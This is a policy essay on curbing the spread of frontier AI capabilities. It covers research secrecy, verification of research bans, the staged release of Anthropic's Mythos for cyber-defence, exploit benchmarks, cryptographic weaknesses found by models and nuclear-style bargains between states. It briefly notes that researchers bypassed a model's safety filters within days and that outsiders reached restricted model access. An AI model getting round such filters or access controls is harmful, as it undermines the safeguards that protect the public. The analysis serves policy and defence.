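Companies can also keep their know-how secret while leaving their employees free to move. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or training compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that if leading developers neither publish nor leak their methods, everyone else will have only what the open-source community knows, which may be several months behind the frontier. That delay is worthwhile but hard to maintain, because an important method may take only a few sentences to explain, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish many of theirs. Secrecy also makes it harder for outside scientists to check safety claims.

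A government could go further and forbid publication. The main precedent is American nuclear law. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also lets officials block the publication of patent applications that affect national security.

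The courts have never settled how far the "born secret" doctrine can go. In 1979 the government won a temporary order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had pieced the article together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. The doctrine has worked better within weapons laboratories, whose staff agree to secrecy, than against outsiders.

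A government that wanted to censor AI research could feasibly read all of it. Authors submitted more than 21,000 papers to NeurIPS in 2025, and at two hours each, about 25 full-time reviewers could read them in a year. Judging which papers matter would be much harder. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer was mainly about machine translation, so a censor would have had to foresee what others would do with it. An American ban on publishing would also leave researchers in China free to publish, so it would have little effect without Beijing's agreement.

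### Paying scientists to stay

After the Soviet Union collapsed, its weapons scientists went months without pay. In 1992 Russian officials stopped dozens of missile engineers who were about to fly to North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia responded by setting up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. The center began work in 1994 and paid tens of thousands of former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

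Scientists did not leave for hostile states in large numbers, though nobody knows how many would have gone without the money. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and found that about a fifth would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Those with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. Some of the money did not go to weapons scientists. In 2007 the US Government Accountability Office checked projects in a similar Energy Department programme and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists in them had never claimed any weapons experience. Keeping nearly everyone at home may not be enough. The IAEA later reported strong signs that one foreign expert, whom press reports identified as a former Soviet weapons scientist, had helped Iran with explosives research from about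 1996. Russia left the centre in 2015.

The programme was cheap because its scientists were poor, but a modest grant wouldn't win over a leading AI researcher today, since companies pay the best of them millions of dollars a year. Grants would become useful again if an agreement put these researchers out of work. Replacing an annual income of $500,000 for each of 20,000 researchers would cost $10 billion a year, a small fraction of what the industry spends on data centres.

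### Verifying a limit on research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published by Aaron Scher of MIRI in June 2026, examines how governments could check compliance with such an agreement, which would ban research that makes frontier models more capable. They would have to watch thousands of people if the agreement covered the technical staff of frontier companies, and tens of millions if it covered all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate, which is similar to the number of scientists the Moscow centre supported. Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing.

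Scher lists 28 measures and rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as probably the best ways to find a secret project. An agreement could give informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, as the American securities regulator does, and offer their families asylum. To protect trade secrets, AI systems could read all the research code at companies that declare their work and flag only suspected violations. Inspectors could also work at these companies full time, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Scher suggests letting inspectors search any site at short notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, although no state has ever used that provision.

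Small experiments would be very hard to detect. About half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster of that size. But researchers still have to test promising ideas at a larger scale, which requires a data centre that inspectors could monitor. Limits on research and limits on chips therefore work better together.

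A ban would also work by discouraging people and investors. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. If progress were proportional to effort, which nobody has shown, a year of progress at the earlier rate would then take between 10 and 100 years. Barnett warns that determined researchers could move to a country that refuses to take part. To prevent this, a government would need exit controls like China's. Scher acknowledges that officials could misuse some of these measures to suppress dissent or legitimate science. This risk seems a strong reason to begin with whistleblower protection, which costs little and restricts nobody.

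### When AI does the research

All these controls on people lose value if AI can do the research. In a securities filing in October 2026, reported by the news site Infobae, Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. That doesn't mean research went 45 times faster, because someone still has to choose the experiments and wait for the chips to run them.

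Another of Anthropic's figures measures research more directly. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overrate work done by a similar system. Even if the true share was half as large, it had grown very quickly.

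Partial automation makes an experienced researcher more valuable. If AI does a share *s* of the work and people take as long as before to do the rest, each person can complete 1/(1 − *s*) times as much, provided there are enough chips. Output per person rises to 1.35 times its earlier level when AI does 26 per cent of the work, and to ten times when it does 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, a state that recruited ten good researchers and had access to the same models would gain as much output as a hundred could have produced without AI.

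Once AI can do nearly all of the research, including choosing what to try, a state with chips and a sufficiently capable model would no longer need experts. Anyone who copied the model would also get much of the know-how that once had to come from people. Scher points out that AI systems doing research would be harder to detect than human researchers, though monitoring them would raise fewer legal and moral objections. States with many chips and few experts would gain the most, so a government that wanted to keep frontier research from spreading would have to rely on controlling chips and guarding model weights.

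## Controlling cyber-offence

A model that can do a software engineer's work can also find flaws in other people's software. Security specialists call such a flaw a vulnerability. An exploit is a way to use a vulnerability, for example to crash a machine or take it over, and a patch is an update that removes the vulnerability. A vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it.

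Hacking ability is harder to control than compute and easier to control than information operations. The strongest results come from a few frontier models, so withholding them denies other states some hacking ability for a while, whereas an old model writes propaganda well enough. But nobody can cleanly separate hacking skill from ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes the security skills of the company's Mythos model to its general ability to understand and modify complex software. Defenders such as banks also need the same skill as attackers to find the holes in their own systems.

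It is also hard to tell who has the capability. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings, replying to a paper by Kyle Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, points out that computers lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes arms control easier.

### The staged release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, and declined to release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The aim was to let them find and fix flaws before anyone else had a comparable model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, enough for 800 billion output tokens at the programme's price of $125 per million.

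The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. On 2 June Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations to the project, in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that many other companies will have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and that some could release them without safeguards. It also estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the best tools to defend themselves. About 200 organisations had those tools at the time.

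The White House had opposed an earlier plan to expand the programme to 120 organisations. It feared misuse and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without slowing the service to federal agencies, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. OpenAI offered access more widely, making a somewhat weaker security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, available in April to thousands of defenders whose identities it had checked.

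Giving more organisations access protects more systems but makes leaks more likely. If each organisation has a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a month is about 5 per cent with 50 organisations, 18 per cent with 200 and 95 per cent with 3,000. Even when only a small group had access to Mythos, members of a private online forum got in on the day of the announcement. But outsiders who got in this way would be using accounts, which a company can close.

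Companies can also release a model's capabilities in stages. When OpenAI prepared to release its Astra model in September 2026, it said the model had reached the "critical" level on OpenAI's cyber-risk scale. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the public would get the model, but only trusted testers would initially get its strongest hacking abilities. This approach depends on filters that users cannot bypass, and Amazon's researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's within days.

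### How large the advance was

Some security specialists soon thought the alarm about Mythos was excessive, as Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the most careful public answer to that question, and treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills.

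To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend (90 per cent range: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons found the two models equal, partly because they used an unfinished version of Mythos and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests.

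Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also found significant progress on simulated attacks with many steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos completed one entire simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that both Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

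The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. The 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked recorded 2.4 times the 2025 level of serious flaws in April and 3.6 times in May. A better model could explain this, but so could the $100 million of free use, which let defenders search far more code. The security firm AISLE showed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as Mythos's discoveries, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier AI tools.

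Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This matters because people have to check the reports.

The division between finding flaws and exploiting them is somewhat encouraging for non-proliferation. Defenders mostly need to find and fix flaws, which cheaper and more widely available models can help with. Attackers also need a working exploit, and frontier models are furthest ahead at producing those. The two skills overlap, though, because defenders use exploits to confirm that a flaw is real.

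### Removing hacking material from a model's training

A developer can try to keep a model from learning how to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot AI removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 per cent.

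The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model (9.5 of 57.5 points). The rest of the improvement seems to come from general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot could not remove without making the product worse. Moonshot also published the weights in November, so a state with a collection of hacking material can train the model further and probably recover much of the lost capability.

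The step still makes misuse harder for people who can't retrain a model, such as most petty criminals, though it would do little to stop an intelligence service. It also shows that a Chinese company will give up some performance for safety without the United States demanding it.

### Which governments got access

Governments wanted the restricted models, partly to learn what attackers would soon be able to do. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes governments and major companies around the world clamouring for access in May.

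Britain was among the first to get Claude Mythos, through AISI. In mid-May, after talks in Tokyo with the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that Japan would have Mythos within two weeks. Japan Today's *Japan's Megabanks Get Anthropic's Claude Mythos After US Treasury Brokers Sovereign Access* presents this as an arrangement between governments, with Japan's largest banks as the users.

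The European Union had more difficulty getting access. Officials told the European Commission that it would need American permission, according to TechNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*. Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it days later when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from the newest models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), written just after Commerce lifted the ban, presumed that the EU would regain access. Members of the G7, a group of large democracies, also discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which Chatham House expects to make other countries more afraid of falling behind.

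A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic staff for access to Mythos at a private meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, and the staff refused. American officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. In India, the known requests came from companies. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the payment firms Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 wanted access to test their own systems.

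Access therefore depended more on a country's relations with Washington than on how exposed its systems were. This is understandable for a capability that can also be used to attack, but it leaves gaps that hurt countries with access too, since American companies use software and suppliers from countries without it. Chatham House adds that excluding allied safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a common crisis.

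### Why leading states will not give it up

Intelligence agencies routinely use hacking to read foreign governments' messages and track foreign armies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which does this for the United States, had Mythos by April, although Axios' *Scoop* (2026) could not establish how it was using the model. The Financial Times later reported that the agency was using it in offensive operations. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* gives the rationale that America's adversaries will surely do the same. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers work inside the NSA to adapt the model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* mentions networks in China and Iran as possible targets and says it is unclear whether the engineers take part in live operations.

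Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in November 2026 that China was highly likely to use AI often in hacking operations by 2028. China's foreign ministry called this a smear and asked for new rules under the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). Neither China nor the United States has offered to stop such operations.

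An agreement to stop would also be unusually hard to check. If a state shows inspectors a zero-day, the software's maker can patch the flaw and make the weapon useless, whereas a missile still works after inspection. Vaynman and Volpe's disclosure problem is therefore most severe for cyber weapons.

Government agencies are tempted to keep secret the software flaws they find. In the United States, an interagency committee decides case by case whether to tell the maker, under rules the White House published in 2017. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its own review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours of discovering them, which gives the government early knowledge of those flaws.

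Better models may weaken the case for hoarding software flaws. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and found that outsiders discovered and published about 5.7 per cent of the underlying flaws in a year. At that rate, a flaw has an 89 per cent chance of staying secret for two years. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50 per cent, the chance would fall to 25 per cent, and an agency that kept a flaw secret would more often leave its own country's hospitals exposed to a rival that had found the same flaw. But an agency with a frontier model can replace lost flaws quickly, so AI may make old stockpiles less valuable without making states more willing to give up hacking.

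### Older controls on hacking tools

Before AI, a state that couldn't build its own hacking tools could buy them. Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment counted at least 74 governments that bought spyware or tools for extracting data from devices between 2011 and 2023. There have been two international efforts to restrain this trade.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, that agree on lists of military and dual-use goods to control. Each state applies the lists through its own laws. In December 2013 the members added systems for creating, delivering or commanding "intrusion software", which they defined, roughly, as software that evades a computer's defences to take data or change how a program runs. They also added the technology for developing such software.

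Researchers objected that they do many of the same things when they test a system or report a flaw to its maker abroad. The US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015, received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile, and withdrew the draft. That year Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo because moving the winning entries across borders was legally difficult. In 2017 the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

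Governments applied the controls unevenly. Italy granted the spyware firm Hacking Team a broad export licence, then revoked it in 2016 after leaked files showed sales to repressive governments. Israel, which is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but follows similar lists, approved foreign sales of NSO Group's Pegasus, which several governments used against journalists and dissidents. Licensing can block a sale only if the exporting state disapproves of it, and Israel often saw such sales as diplomatically useful.

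Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 more than 20 governments endorsed a voluntary code of practice for states on matters such as lawful use, oversight and the choice of suppliers. It treats some uses by police and intelligence agencies as legitimate. Israel, where the spyware company NSO Group is based, did not sign. A national export restriction probably affected NSO more than the code did. The United States put the company on its Entity List in November 2021, which made investors and suppliers wary of it.

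Neither the Wassenaar controls nor the Pall Mall code fits frontier models well. Wassenaar covers products specially designed for intrusion, which excludes general-purpose models but might include a version trained for security work. The Pall Mall code is written for vendors that sell and maintain tools, but a government with a strong open-weight model and a few capable staff can do without a vendor. The older controls are still worth keeping for states that have neither the model nor the staff. The dispute over Wassenaar shows that rules on AI should exempt defensive research from the start.

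### What delay buys

By June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) were warning that the timeline for AI-driven attacks was "not years, it is months" (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). Uren (2026) infers in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the agencies no longer believe anyone can confine the capability to well-meaning users. If so, restriction can only delay the spread of the capability. In an open letter in August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others called the period of delay the "defenders' window" (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026).

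A simple model, with an invented rate of patching, shows roughly how much the time helps. It assumes that a patch exists on day 0 and that owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 60 days, so the share still exposed after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/60). The last column assumes instead that a tenth of owners never patch.

| Delay before attackers have the capability | Still exposed | Still exposed if a tenth never patch |
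|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 50% | 55% |
| 3 months | 35% | 42% |
| 6½ months | 10% | 19% |
| 12 months | 1.5% | 11% |

The best open-weight model trailed the closed ones by roughly three months overall in December 2026, but Epoch AI estimated in October that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months. A lag that long would help considerably, because the exposed share fell from about a third to about a tenth during the second three months.

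Faster patching reduces the number of exposed systems, as longer denial does. If owners fixed half the remaining vulnerable systems every 30 days, 12.5 per cent would still be exposed after three months, the same share as after six months if they fixed half every 60 days. A government can pay for faster patching in its own hospitals without anyone else's agreement, whereas a longer delay requires the cooperation of every developer near the frontier.

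The model leaves out several things, and most of these omissions make delay look better than it is. It counts time only from when a patch exists, but Anthropic says that checking, reporting and fixing flaws have become the bottleneck. If the patch takes 45 days to write, 59 per cent of systems are still exposed after three months, not 35 per cent. A patch can also draw attackers' attention to the flaw it fixes. Exposure is also uneven, because hospitals and factories often run old equipment that they can't easily switch off. One unpatched machine may be enough to let an attacker into a network.

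Software also keeps acquiring new flaws. At the model's patching rate, a flaw stays open on an average system for about 87 days after the patch appears. If a product has one new serious flaw a month, its average user has about three open at any time, no matter how long users have had to patch the first batch. Lasting improvement requires writing software with fewer flaws, which the same AI models can help to do.

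The WannaCry attack of 2017 shows how slow patching can be. The NSA had kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for its own use, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's exploit for it. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March, and the group published the exploit a month later. WannaCry, which the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, used the exploit to spread on 12 May, 59 days after the patch, and disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England.

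### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Some weaknesses take much longer to fix. Most online security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but working out the primes from the answer could take it longer than the age of the universe. A faster method of solving one of these problems would simultaneously affect every product that relies on that problem being hard.

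Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how researchers used the company's Mythos Preview model to find a weakness in HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography "currently in use". On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. Bloomingbit, a financial news site, relayed a Financial Times report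 that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards that the American standards agency NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. These standards use different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect them. Some early reports confused the findings with a theoretical quantum attack, published by Anthropic on 30 November, on two of the standards. Both companies brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

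Governments responded with urgency about the remedy and calm about the danger:

- **United States.** The NSA told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up the switch immediately. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* notes that some equipment can't be updated after purchase, so operators may have to replace it.
- **Britain.** The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and said he had learned of it through classified American channels, according to Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The NCSC kept its existing deadline, the end of 2030, for the highest-priority systems.
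- **Germany.** The federal cybersecurity agency saw no immediate, widespread threat but could not rule out that current methods would fail in the foreseeable future, Arab News' *Germany’s cybersecurity agency urges AI-proof encryption upgrades* reports.
- **European Union.** A spokesman pointed to an existing agreement to protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030, in Bangla Mirror's *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026).

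Withholding the methods is a reasonable form of non-proliferation, but it may not work for long. Anyone with a strong model for mathematics now knows that there is something to find, which makes the search more attractive. The companies acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a 30 November report in which researchers in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to withstand future computers. This makes a long American monopoly less likely, though it does not prove that Chinese models could repeat the American discovery.

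Secrecy also has to last longer here than for an ordinary flaw. Suppose half of the remaining systems switch to the new standards each year, leaving about 6 per cent still to switch after four years. If a rival found the weakness within six months, 71 per cent of the systems would still be exposed, compared with 12.5 per cent for the ordinary flaw, where owners patch half of the remaining systems every 60 days. Britain starts from a better position, because post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of its internet traffic.

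Switching can't protect messages that a foreign agency has already recorded. Intelligence services store encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later, and if the weakness affects encryption rather than, say, digital signatures, whoever learns of it may be able to read years of old messages. The NSA has known about the discovery for longer than most foreign governments. No public evidence shows that it has used the knowledge to read stored messages, but governments that learned of it later will assume that it might.

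## Bargaining with states that are asked to go without

Chip licences, account bans and restricted releases all work by denying access, and they become harder to enforce as more governments resent them. The US government can prosecute a smuggler, but it needs customs officers in Singapore and Malaysia to find others. Most states will cooperate willingly only if they get something they value more than what they give up.

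### What the nuclear powers paid for

In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, the political scientist Verdier (2008) models the nuclear powers as a single buyer of other states' restraint. A state's price is what it would gain from the bomb in its rivalry with a neighbour, minus the cost of building it and any penalty for staying outside the nonproliferation treaty. A state that puts these at 10, 3 and 2 needs a payment of 5.

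That state could also sign, take the payment and build in secret. If inspectors miss half of all cheats, the penalty for those they catch has to be at least 9 to deter cheating, and at least 65 if they miss nine in ten. An AI agreement that covered copied weights or small experiments would be closer to the nine-in-ten case, because both are very hard to detect.

The buyer can offer every state the same treaty, negotiate with each one separately, or combine the two. A treaty saves on negotiation but overpays states that would have settled for less. Suppose ten states have prices of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, each separate negotiation costs the buyer 2.5, and each state's restraint is worth 9. The buyer does best with a treaty that pays 3 and brings in the three cheapest states, plus separate deals with the next three. It should leave out the other four, since the cheapest of them would cost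 9.5 including negotiation, more than its restraint is worth.

Verdier finds the same three layers in the nuclear regime. Mexico, Peru and Morocco were at peace with their neighbours and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty quickly, mainly for access to nuclear fuel and technology. Others needed a separate deal. In the 1970s, when South Korea planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction there and promised to keep its troops in the country. Israel, India and Pakistan never signed and North Korea left, so the regime failed to restrain some of the states that wanted the bomb most.

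Verdier tested the model on data from 157 countries. A superpower's defence guarantee raised the rate at which states ratified the treaty by 71 per cent, and a long-running rivalry with a neighbour lowered it by 41 per cent. Latin American states with an American defence pact were an exception that Verdier could not explain.

States would want more in return for giving up AI than for giving up nuclear weapons. Many governments had no use for a bomb, but nearly all have a use for AI, so few would agree to do without it for little in return. The leading states can reduce what they have to offer by asking for less. A government might agree not to train frontier models or hold their weights if it could count on using them. The closest equivalent to a security guarantee would be early access to the models that find software flaws, which Japan negotiated in 2026.

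### When suppliers compete

Verdier's model assumes that the nuclear powers act together, and for a while they did not. After India's 1974 test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales. The group soon split, with the United States, Canada and Australia, which held most of the uranium, on one side and European states that wanted to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants on the other. It did not meet for thirteen years. Between 1977 and 1991, states ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty at about half the rate of the years before and after. Some of the drop may have occurred because the states that were easiest to recruit had already joined, and the end of the Cold War helped the later recovery.

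*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) treats this kind of competition as central to explaining proliferation. Exporters fear losing customers to one another, so they offer better technology on looser terms. A buyer that can play any four of ten suppliers off against each other has 210 possible combinations. Even a buyer that talks to only one supplier benefits, because that supplier knows about the others. Great powers can restrain the trade by forming a cartel, but they are less able to do so when their rivalry is more intense.

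The dates are consistent with this explanation. Gheorghe counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, when the United States had no equal. But three periods are too few to distinguish this explanation from others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, took effect near the end of the first period, so it could also account for the decline.

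Gheorghe's theory suggests that 2026 is an unpromising time to limit the spread of AI capabilities, because two great powers are competing intensely and both are suppliers. But the theory makes an exception when a buyer faces a single seller, and the market for advanced chips is close to that because Nvidia still far outproduces Huawei. The market for models is different, since a government can choose among several American and Chinese companies and can download some of the Chinese models for free.

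### What Washington and Beijing offer

The main American offer is the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025. Companies form consortia and propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, which American officials promote to foreign buyers. One of the order's stated aims is to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries" (quoted in Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, 2026). Chinese companies can't join a consortium, and the packages have to exclude Chinese technology from every important layer.

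The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports that companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026. On 16 November the Commerce Department approved the first 33 consortia, whose exports get priority in licence reviews (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). It released its rule on remote access to chips the same day, so a government in South-East Asia received both an export offer and a new licence requirement from the same department.

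*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the programme should serve American strategy instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. That seems right for a non-proliferation bargain too, since a country that could buy the same package without the programme has no reason to give up anything for it.

Favoured states get their own arrangements. In November 2026 the United States agreed to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). In January of that year, Israel and Qatar had joined an American-led framework on AI and its supply chains within 48 hours of each other, which Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) celebrates as a diplomatic achievement. India also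 belongs to the framework. In Verdier's terms, Washington has many separate deals and a list of excluded states, but no general treaty that a country such as Kenya could sign.

China's offer is easier to accept. In September 2024 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, presented an *AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All* at the United Nations, promising training courses and technical cooperation for developing countries. In July 2025 China followed with a *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which included support for open-source development and for computing infrastructure in poorer states. On the same occasion Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with Shanghai as its likely seat.

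| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Main offer** | Advanced chips, packaged with models, security and applications | Open-weight models, training and a new international organisation |
| **Main condition** | Limits on Chinese customers, with checks on who rents the chips | Few in its published plans |
| **What is missing** | Assurance that supply will continue | Large numbers of advanced chips |
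| **Can it withdraw the offer?** | Yes, by refusing new chips or closing accounts | Only for future models, since nobody can recall published weights |

According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, each consortium that applies has to name the foreign competition in its target market. A proposal is stronger if American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. A government that wants a better American offer therefore has a reason to be seen talking to Huawei, which is very close to what Gheorghe describes.

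Rivalry between the United States and China has already prevented them from jointly restricting access to AI models, except for the few that both keep closed. It has not yet had the same effect on chips, because China has so few to sell. If Huawei exported enough chips to equip a sizeable foreign data centre, Washington would have to loosen its conditions or lose customers, and the bargain would become harder to enforce.

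### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, proposed a more general bargain in 2024. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, suggests that the United States and its democratic allies lead a group whose members make three commitments:

- **Safety regulation.** Each member regulates frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, under common standards.
- **Benefit-sharing.** The states that gain most from AI help the others to use it, through subsidised access to models, reserved computing capacity, training or cash.
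- **Non-proliferation.** Members coordinate export controls and security so that outsiders can't build or steal high-risk systems.

Benefit-sharing compensates states for accepting the rules, and the controls stop outsiders from undercutting them. A member that broke the rules could lose its access to advanced chips and models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which a state could not import advanced chips until its AI regulation was internationally certified.

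The name and the basic exchange come from Atoms for Peace, the policy President Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. The United States would help other countries with peaceful nuclear technology, and an international agency would monitor how they used it. The speech led to the creation of the IAEA.

Sharing civil nuclear technology helped some states towards the bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. Victor Gilinsky, a former American nuclear regulator, called nuclear energy programmes "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons". *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2022) quotes the remark and disagrees, arguing that a civil programme makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and gives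 the state more to lose from sanctions.

Only half of Miller's reply applies to AI. A country with many American data centres would have a lot to lose if the supply of chips stopped, but a foreign observer who can see the data centres still can't easily tell what runs on them. O'Keefe recognises that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights it had received.

Inference is therefore the safest thing to share, on machines where the supplier can cut off service. The nuclear precedent is the United Arab Emirates, which agreed with the United States in 2009 not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on its territory, and went on to build four power reactors with a South Korean company. It gave up the stages of the process that lead most directly to a bomb but could still generate nuclear power. A state that renounced frontier training but had guaranteed inference would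 be making a similar trade, except that it would keep access to some dangerous capabilities, because a frontier model can write an exploit during inference, while a power reactor can't explode like a bomb.

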